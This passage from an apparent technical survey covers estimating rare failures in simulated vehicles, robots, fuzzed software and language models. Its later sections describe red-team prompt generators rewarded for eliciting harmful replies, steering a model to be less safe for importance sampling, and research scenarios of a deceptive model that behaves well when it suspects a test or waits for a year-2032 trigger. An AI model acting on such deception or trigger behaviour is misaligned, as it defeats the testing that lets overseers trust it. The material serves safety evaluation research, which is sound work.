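Probability estimates for rare failures are especially sensitive to such errors. If a system that fails at $x_1 \ge 3$ in the simulator really fails at $x_1 \ge 2.8$, the true failure probability is 1.9 times the estimate. If the simulated boundary is at 5 and the real one is at 4.8, the true probability is 2.8 times the estimate. The simulator also assigns zero probability to events that nobody built into it. Sinha and colleagues point out that in their setting every failure lies in the modelled domain by definition, and warn that a gap between the modelled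 and the real environment could make people overconfident. They suggest using anomaly detection after deployment to monitor for conditions unlike those the testers modelled.

Real-world testing avoids this gap, and O'Kelly and colleagues call it in some sense still the gold standard. But it endangers the public, and they cite a study estimating that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions.

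Real runs can still test part of a simulated estimate. Multilevel splitting estimates how often the system comes within each threshold of failure, so it also predicts the rate of near misses. If the simulator puts one run in a hundred below the second threshold, 10,000 real runs should contain about 100 such near misses. A count of 300 would mean that the simulator or the disturbance model is wrong. A count close to 100 would support the first two factors in the product. The remaining factors, which take the estimate from one in a hundred to one in a million, would still come from the simulator alone.

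## Searching for many kinds of failure without a probability model

Near misses in real runs can reveal a mistake in the disturbance model, but some testers have no credible model. Early in a design, they don't know how often each part will break. Nor can anyone write down a distribution over the requests people will type into a language model, or over the kitchens where a household robot will work. Without $p(x)$, testers can't estimate a failure probability or sample from a failure distribution, and a single counterexample reveals only one fault.

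*Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery* (Hulse and Irshad, 2022) addresses this problem for engineers designing a new vehicle. The engineers list the ways each component can deviate from normal, simulate the combinations and sort the outcomes into clusters. For a simulated rover that follows a line on the ground, this method revealed a wider range of dangerous paths than faults identified by hand did. The simulations also took a lot of computation. Ten components with five possible states each have almost ten million combinations, many of which may never occur in a real vehicle.

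Hulse and Irshad also explain that engineers can add a countermeasure without knowing the fault's probability if the countermeasure has no drawbacks, as with a software rule that applies only in one fault state. If it adds weight or reduces efficiency, they need to know how often the fault will occur.

### Choosing what counts as different

When there are too many combinations to simulate, the tester can search directly for varied failures. The tester first chooses one or more *descriptors*, which are properties of a run such as the distance between two objects or the speed of an oncoming car. Two failures count as different if their descriptor values differ enough.

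This choice determines which failures the search keeps separate. In the two-region example, the system fails in the half-plane $x_1 \ge 3$ and in a small disc around $(-2, 0)$. Suppose both coordinates range from −5 to 5 and the tester uses $x_1$ as the descriptor, divided into ten cells of width 1. A perfect search that keeps the worst run in each cell then returns four failures, two from the half-plane and two from the disc, which straddles the border between two cells.

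If the tester uses $x_2$ instead, the search returns ten failures, all in the half-plane. The disc shares its two cells with half-plane failures that have a lower robustness value, so the search keeps those instead. Neither result shows how common each kind of failure is. The disc accounts for 11% of failures under the disturbance model, but it supplies half of the collection with $x_1$ and none of it with $x_2$.

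### Keeping the worst run in every cell

Methods that look for a collection of runs that are both severe and varied belong to *quality-diversity* search. The best-known one, *MAP-Elites*, works as follows:

1. Divide the range of the descriptors into cells.
2. Simulate a batch of random disturbances and compute the robustness value and descriptors of each run.
3. Store a run if its cell is empty or if it is worse than the run already there.
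4. Pick one of the stored disturbances at random, change it slightly and simulate it.
5. Go back to step 3 until the simulation budget runs out.

Researchers call the collection an *archive*. A severe failure can replace only the run in its own cell, so it can't displace milder failures of other kinds. The archive also keeps safe runs in cells where the search has found nothing worse, and a small change to one of them may produce a failure in a neighbouring cell.

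Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle on a table the person wants and helps to reach it. With two bottles, the disturbance consists of nine numbers, four for the bottles' positions and five for sideways deviations in the person's path. They scored a run as worse the longer the robot took, up to a limit of ten seconds.

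They wanted to know how imprecise the person could be, and how close together the bottles could stand, before the robot failed. They were not looking for the worst case, such as a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, which they considered easy to find and unlikely. They compared MAP-Elites with uniformly random runs and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer that repeatedly adjusts a normal distribution towards better candidates. Each method had 10,000 runs per trial, and the table gives the average share of cells filled over five trials.

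| Descriptors | MAP-Elites | CMA-ES | Random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; how rationally the person steers | 62.8% | 24.8% | 22.3% |
| Distance between two bottles; size of the deviations | 63.0% | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| Distance to the nearest of two other bottles; size of the deviations | 57.4% | 34.5% | 41.9% |

These shares include cells that contain only successful runs, so they measure how widely a method searched, not how many kinds of failure it found. A second measure, the *QD-score*, adds up the severity of the runs in all cells. With the descriptors in the first row, MAP-Elites scored 10,128 and CMA-ES 4,540. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites and 7.3 seconds for CMA-ES. CMA-ES found slower runs on average but filled far fewer cells.

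Random runs leave cells empty because uniform disturbances don't produce uniform descriptors. Each of the five deviations varies between −5 and 5 centimetres, and the descriptor is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is below 1 centimetre in only about one random run in 19,000, because all five deviations must be small. Ten thousand random runs would probably include nobody who steers almost perfectly.

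The most surprising failure occurred with such a person. When one bottle stood behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer one even though the person kept steering towards the farther one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which drops near any bottle and makes the robot overconfident that it has reached the right one. Removing the drop solved the problem in the examples they checked. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm.

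None of their descriptors measured whether the bottles stood in line. They found this pattern by replaying runs from the archive, and they suggest adding alignment as a descriptor in a later search. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) gives an example of a descriptor aimed at the causes of failure, the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong goal. The archive then contains failures in which the robot misunderstood the person and others in which it guessed the goal correctly but still didn't reach it.

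### Robots that follow written instructions

Newer robots often use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests three such models on ten simulated tasks of picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The search varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, as well as some colours. If a change makes the instruction false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should stand next to, a program moves the objects as little as possible to make it true again.

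They take their descriptors from the model under test. They record the activity in the network's last hidden layer just before the model's first action and compress it to two numbers, which place each test in a 100 × 100 grid. The tester doesn't have to guess which differences matter, but the grid cells have no obvious meaning, and the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the recorded activity.

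The search runs each scene four times and scores it by the share of runs that fail. A scene scores zero if all four runs fail, because Zhao and colleagues want to retrain the model on its own successes and so need scenes it can sometimes handle. This rule discards many of the most serious failures. If the model fails in a scene 90% of the time, that scene has a 66% chance of scoring zero.

Uniform sampling from the whole permitted range of scenes produced no usable scene for the model π0-FAST in 3,200 runs, because the model failed so consistently. On its own, the zero count could be mistaken for evidence that the model was robust.

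The table shows how often the unmodified models succeeded on the standard tasks and on scenes from three searches. The random search stayed close to the standard scenes, and CMA-ES optimized only for a high failure rate.

| Model | Standard tasks | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Quality-diversity scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
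| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

The quality-diversity scenes were the hardest only for π0.5, but for all three models they looked more varied than the other scenes, according to an image-comparison network that the search did not use. π0.5 succeeded in 81.8% of the quality-diversity scenes after it was retrained on successful runs from other scenes of the same kind. The percentages for the searched scenes are not success rates in ordinary use, because each search kept only scenes where the model had both failed and succeeded.

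Testers can make far fewer runs on a real robot than in simulation. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tries to predict from runs in ordinary conditions how a robot's policy will perform in unusual ones. *Failure Prediction from Few Expert Demonstrations* starts with exhaustive simulation, then uses a few runs on a real robot arm to learn which failures also occur there. Its results, for an arm that pushes a T-shaped block, are preliminary.

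### Prompts that make language models fail

For a language model, the disturbance is the user's prompt, and testers often train a second language model to write test prompts. A third model, the judge, scores how harmful the reply is, and the generator learns by reinforcement learning to raise this score. Let $q(x)$ be the generator's distribution over prompts, $r(x)$ the average score of the replies to prompt $x$, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ the generator before training. The usual objective, as Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe it, is

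$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term keeps the prompts close to ordinary language. The best possible generator is

$$q^*(x) \propto q_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

which has the same form as Dawson and Fan's target. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common before training, and their average scores are 0.9 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best generator produces the first kind 2.7 times as often as the second. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it does so 22,000 times as often.

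Training can make the generator stop producing a kind of prompt even when $\lambda$ is large. Maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$, which increases very little when the generator misses a mode. Once the generator stops producing a kind of prompt, it no longer receives scores for it. Wang and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning raises the success rate considerably but makes the prompts very similar. Asking an untrained model for test prompts gives more variety but fewer successes.

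One remedy is to add a novelty reward, which is higher the more a prompt differs from earlier ones. Testers usually measure this difference by shared words or by the distance between numerical representations of the sentences. Wang and colleagues object that two prompts can share few words and still use the same strategy to seek the same kind of harmful reply. They also say earlier attempts to increase diversity lowered the success rate.

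Another remedy is to train the generator to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, using a *generative flow network*. Prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 then appear in a ratio of nine to eight. This doesn't produce the failure distribution, because the reward doesn't measure how likely users are to type each prompt. How often each kind of prompt appears also depends on how many prompts of that kind exist. If one kind has a thousand successful wordings and another has ten with similar rewards, the generator produces the first kind about a hundred times as often.

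Reward-proportional training can itself collapse. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe generative flow networks as notoriously unstable and say that noisy scores make the collapse worse. Standard training has to estimate the total reward of all prompts, but their version compares prompts in pairs, so the unknown total cancels out, as $P_F$ does in Markov chain Monte Carlo. It also filters out unreliable scores and keeps the generator from settling on gibberish. They report more successful and more diverse prompts than earlier methods.

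Wang and colleagues combine reward-proportional training with a quality-diversity archive. The archive has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of request. They ask the generator for a prompt from a particular cell and multiply three numbers to get its reward: the harmfulness score, the probability that the reply involves the requested harm, and the probability that the prompt has the requested style. A prompt that produces a harmful reply therefore gets a low reward if it belongs in another cell. They divide the styles among four generators and use earlier prompts from each cell of the archive for further training.

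The target models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-5-Chat. Wang and colleagues report that their method improved on the best earlier methods by 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in the share of cells filled. Part of this gain is expected because they trained their generators on the same two descriptors that define the scores. The scores also depend on judge models, which determine whether a reply is harmful and which cell a prompt belongs in. A judge that assigns styles inconsistently can make similar prompts look diverse.

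### Dividing up the whole input space

An archive contains no information about disturbances that the search never tried. When the disturbance has only a few components, the tester can try to account for the entire permitted range. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, divide this range into boxes and classify each one as safe, failing or undecided. They want to find every failing region, however mild its failures, while an optimizer concentrates on the worst. The method works as follows:

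1. Start with one undecided box that contains all permitted disturbances.
2. Simulate several points in each undecided box, some spread across it and others where a low robustness value seems likely.
3. Fit a *Gaussian process* in each box. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness value at untested points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Classify the box as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest robustness value is above zero. Classify it as failing if even an optimistic estimate of its highest value is below zero.
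5. Split the remaining boxes and repeat, until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size.

The method also uses some runs to recheck boxes it has already classified, and reopens a box if new results cast doubt on its classification. At the end, it reports the share of the permitted volume that lies in failing boxes. If all the classifications are correct, the true share lies between this figure and the combined share of the failing and undecided boxes.

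Pedrielli and colleagues also derive probabilistic bounds on the volume that the method misclassifies. These bounds depend on the Gaussian processes, which may classify a box as safe if it contains a narrow failure region that no test point came near. The number of boxes also limits the method, because halving the range of every component once gives 32 boxes for a disturbance with five components and more than 33 million for the 25 numbers in the robot scenes.

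Pedrielli and colleagues say that the failing volume helps engineers understand how likely the system is to fail. This holds only if all permitted disturbances are about equally likely. In the two-region example with both coordinates between −5 and 5, 20% of the volume fails, but the failure probability under the normal disturbance model is 0.15%. Widening the range to between −10 and 10 raises the failing share to 35% of the volume without changing the failure probability. In the smaller range, the disc makes up about one part in 2,500 of the failing volume but accounts for 11% of the failures.

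A list of boxes can also be hard for an engineer to interpret. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* instead describes failures in temporal logic, using a genetic algorithm to search for a formula such that disturbances satisfying it make the system fail. For a car at a crossing, the formula could state that the pedestrian speeds up within the first second.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

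Even without a disturbance model, a tester can estimate how much variety remains undiscovered. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, traces to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a tester has collected $n$ failures and $f_1$ kinds occur exactly once among them, the probability that the next failure is of a new kind is approximately

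$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, let kind $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of all failures, and let the tester draw the failures independently. The probability that this kind occurs exactly once is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

Each term on the right is the probability that kind $i$ is absent from $n-1$ failures and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the probability of finding a new kind after $n-1$ failures, which is almost the same as the probability after $n$. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common they are.

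Suppose a tester has 200 independent failures of ten kinds, which occur 90, 52, 30, 14, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three kinds occur once, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 3/200, or 1.5%. A related formula also uses $f_2$, the number of kinds seen exactly twice, to estimate how many kinds there are in total:

$$10 + \frac{199}{200}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = 10 + \frac{199}{200}\cdot\frac{3^2}{2} \approx 14.5 .$$

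About four or five kinds of failure probably remain undiscovered, and together they account for about 1.5% of failures. Both estimates are rough because only three kinds were seen exactly once. They also depend on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these formulas to *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it crash. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a widely used image library and treated each distinct path through the code as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would follow a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or 7×10⁻⁶. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to 8×10⁻⁷.

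No input had crashed the library, so any crash would have counted as a new kind. Böhme therefore treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper limit on the probability that the next input causes a crash. If the inputs were independent draws from one distribution, the rule for runs without failures would give a much lower limit, 3 divided by 63.6 million, or about 5×10⁻⁸. The Good-Turing estimate also indicates how much of the program's behaviour the tests have not explored. Both numbers apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

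If testers count small pieces of code instead of whole paths, one input can reveal many new pieces. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) points out that the expected number of new pieces per input is therefore an upper limit on the probability of finding anything new. If one input in a thousand enters a new function with 20 unseen pieces, the expected number is 20 times the probability.

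A guided search causes a more serious error. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and creates variations of them, so later inputs depend on what earlier ones found. Suppose the tester with 200 failures had tried a few small variations of every new failure, and at least one variation of each had failed in the same way. No kind would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though undiscovered kinds remained.

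In Böhme's own figures, the formula for the total implied after 24 hours that AFL could reach about 5,200 paths, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing greatly underestimate the remaining risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relies on those estimators might need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators that account for this bias.

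Another proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, when the guidance supposedly has little influence left. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing guided with unguided fuzzing and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known.

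Because of the same bias, the estimate can't be applied directly to the other searches in this section. A MAP-Elites archive keeps one run per cell, so if each cell counts as a kind of failure, every failure in the archive is the only one of its kind and the estimate is always 100%. A prompt generator that has collapsed onto two kinds of prompt soon produces both many times, so the estimate is zero. That is correct for this generator, which will produce nothing new, but another generator might find a new kind of failure on its first attempt.

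## Rare harmful outputs of language models

When a test prompt makes a language model give a harmful answer, the tester learns that this can happen, but not how often it will happen among millions of users. Users may rarely type such a prompt, and the same prompt may get a harmless answer the next time.

### The prompt and the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It usually draws each token at random, with probabilities that the network computes from the text so far. Chance therefore enters twice, once when a user picks a prompt $x$ and again when the model draws its answer. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ is harmful, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the *elicitation probability*. If each prompt gets one answer, the failure probability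 is the average of $h$ over the prompts that users send:

$$P_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[h(x)] .$$

Two models can have the same average rate of harmful answers but differ greatly in how those answers are distributed across prompts. Suppose that for model A one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do, while for model B every prompt does so with probability 1/10,000. Over 10,000 random prompts, each model fails about once. But a user who sends one ordinary prompt 10,000 times will almost certainly get nothing harmful from A and has a 63% chance of getting something harmful from B. A filter that recognizes the bad prompts would fix A but not B, because every prompt to B carries the same risk.

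Many tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable token. This gives each prompt one fixed answer and hides the randomness of the model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hides. They sent five models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. For each request they took one greedy answer and 10,000 randomly sampled ones, and a judge model decided which were harmful.

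| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes may account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, about 18% of requests would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000, enough to explain the whole figure for Olmo-3-7B. The error rate would have to be nearly seven times higher to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

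### When a search may never find the input

The estimators described so far for vehicles and robots all need some failures to work with. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued that testers may never find an example of an AI system's worst behaviours. Its example is an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. The acceptable rate of such suggestions is so low that a search may not find a single input that triggers one, and if testers train the model on the inputs they have found, they still don't know how many remain. Users may later try inputs that the testers didn't consider, or search with more resources. A capable model with harmful aims might also behave well whenever it suspects a test.

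Under one proposal, the tester treats the *red team*, the people or programs attacking the model, as a random process that produces inputs. Each attempt has some probability of success, even if none has succeeded yet, and the tester tries to estimate that probability from the network's internal structure.

Suppose an alarm goes off only if an answer is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and the tester finds a feature inside the network that drives each one. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, and the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is

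$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40} .$$

Sampling could not produce this number, but the number depends entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If a shared cause switches on all 20 features for one input in a million, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

The Alignment Research Center replies that rough estimates may be good enough. A model that only pretends to be harmless would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its failure rate on the red team's inputs would be tiny but still much higher than a harmless model's, because a harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident.

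It can be possible to estimate the probability of an output even when searching for an input that produces it is infeasible. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is computationally infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that string.

The proposal also has serious gaps. It assumes a program that can recognize a catastrophic answer, and the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build one with the required properties. The red team's process must also be able to produce the triggering input. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the red team can't produce convincing evidence of that year, even a perfect estimate of the failure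 probability on its inputs may be close to zero. When the essay appeared, the center's methods had not beaten importance sampling. Its later post *Competing with sampling* says that matching sampling is the best one can hope for in the fully general case.

### Four estimators on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea in a setting simple enough to check. They used transformers, the usual networks behind language models, with one, two or four layers. They drew prompts from eight distributions, each of which sampled every token independently, for instance from random English words or from the characters of a hexadecimal number. The event was that the model output one particular token next. The model decoded greedily, so only the prompt was random.

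They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method the computation for about 65,000 runs of the model. In that many plain runs, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average. They compared four methods:

- Token-by-token importance sampling makes a token more common in the prompts if gradients suggest that it raises the target's score. It treats each position separately.
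- Importance sampling with a random walk uses MCMC to change whole prompts, so it can pick up combinations of tokens that work only together.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the network's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give about four billion artificial ones.
- The simplest method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then computes the probability that the gap closes.

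Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the decomposition, which did better than the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Token-by-token sampling did best on the smaller models, and the random walk did best on the larger ones. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, larger models probably depend more on interactions between tokens, which a linear approximation misses.

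Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them, because an estimate of zero would otherwise have received an infinite penalty. The ranking therefore shows which estimates contain the most information, and the raw estimates may be less accurate than the scores suggest. The reference values came from 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in that many prompts, so its reference value is uncertain by about 50%.

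The experiment is also far from real use. People don't write prompts by drawing each word independently. A developer worried about one token could block it, but harmful answers are long, and many different wordings do the same harm.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues work with real models and study a problem that developers face before a release: how to predict what a model will do on 100,000 prompts when a test of 1,000 similar prompts has produced no harmful answer. Even when every answer is harmless, some prompts come closer to eliciting harm than others. The pattern among the closest ones can be used to predict how close the worst prompt in a larger set will come.

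They use *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. The forecast takes six steps:

1. Compute the elicitation probability $h(x)$ for each of $m$ test prompts.
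2. Turn it into a score, $\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln h(x))$, which rises as $h(x)$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The $i$-th highest stands for the score that a share $S = i/(m+1)$ of all prompts exceeds.
4. Fit the line $\ln S = a\psi + b$ to these ten points. The slope $a$ is negative.
5. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} .$$

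6. Turn the score back into a probability, $h_n = \exp\bigl(-e^{-Q(n)}\bigr)$.

(Jones and colleagues print $b$ with the opposite sign in the solved formula, which doesn't follow from their fitted line.)

Suppose that, according to the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.52$. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, $Q = -(11.51 - 19.52)/(-5.68) \approx -1.41$, which gives $h_n \approx 0.017$. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\ln h_n$ by two thirds.

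| One prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has an elicitation probability above | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.065 |

With one answer per prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would have about a 12% chance, if the line holds throughout. That is seven times the probability forecast for its worst prompt alone, because the small probabilities of many prompts add up. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful answer.

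Their main experiment used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 when forecasting the chance of any failure. Their method fitted a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They measured average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

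| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Off by a factor of 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a high threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

The average error, a factor of 50, is large, but the errors varied widely. Forecasts for the worst prompt came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. In a safety test, it is worse to forecast too low than too high. The line through the top ten gave too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

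Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly, but a user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the relevant keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of about 1.5. These probabilities were larger than those of fixed sentences, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

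They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for an application, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit. They point out that the option a model picks from two may not match what it does when it acts freely.

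Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a service that answers billions of prompts would need forecasts that span several more.

### Sampling from a less safe model

To score a prompt, the tester needs its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model answers it harmfully. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, measuring it by plain sampling takes hundreds of thousands of answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling on the answers, with a deliberately less safe version of the same model as the proposal distribution.

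They alter the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. An answer's weight is the product of one factor per token, so it can vary as much as the weights for 1,200 noise values in the autopilot test. Two adjustments can limit this variation. The first mixes a share $\alpha$ of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at each token, so no factor can exceed $1/\alpha$. The second has the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest, so every later token has a factor of exactly 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose these settings on a tenth of the requests, then applied the same settings to all of them.

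Importance sampling reportedly matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers drawn by plain sampling would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. On two milder faults, flattering the user and making things up, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the fault was rarest.

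The brute-force check is weakest for very rare outputs, where the method would help most. It used 10,000 answers per request. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, such a sample contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose brute-force sample had no harmful answer. For a true rate of 10⁻⁴, the remaining reference values average about 1.6×10⁻⁴, so even a perfect estimator would seem too low. Some of their estimates go down to 5×10⁻¹², far too low for brute force to confirm. If the altered model rarely gives one kind of harmful answer that the original gives, the estimate will usually miss it, as happened with the pendulum when the proposal pushed it in only one direction.

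Because the estimates needed less computation, the researchers could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 rephrase 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, rephrasing a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 9.3×10⁻⁷ to 0.19, about 200,000 times as high. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions, so a typical rephrasing changes the probability less. Still, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability of harm when another user words the same question differently.

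They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easy test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, so practically every question in the second group also appeared in the first, worded differently.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a proprietary model. The experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason at length first, but Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the formula to reasoning and conversations.

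### Splitting over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a random prompt makes a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly, which wastes computing power. The method needs only the model's answers. It uses multilevel splitting, with the length of an answer as the measure of how near a prompt is to failure.

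Splitting has to change a prompt in small steps, but text is made of discrete tokens. The method therefore draws 200 normally distributed numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the numerical representations of tokens in a second language model, the *surrogate*. A small change to the numbers then changes a few tokens or none.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts led to at least 878 tokens. Among new prompts similar to these, a tenth led to at least 1,719, and in the next round a tenth reached 8,118. In the last round, 33.5% reached the limit of 20,000. The estimated probability is

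$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-4} .$$

This took 3,700 answers, and plain sampling of that many would have found one such case on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all the answers that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text. Both services sample their answers, so these estimates include chance from both the choice of prompt and the sampling. The ten open models decoded greedily, so their estimates include only chance from the choice of prompt.

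Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain Monte Carlo in four cases, running their method five times in each. In every case, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain Monte Carlo. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

The prompts are strings of tokens that no user would write, so the figures are not rates in ordinary use. They also depend heavily on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote too much on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but on only 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. For Mistral-7B, the same change raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Eshra and colleagues say that each surrogate defines a different quantity. With a fixed surrogate, a developer can compare models on the same prompts, but a low rate on one set of artificial prompts does not mean the rate will be low on another.

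### Kinds of prompt that the test lacks

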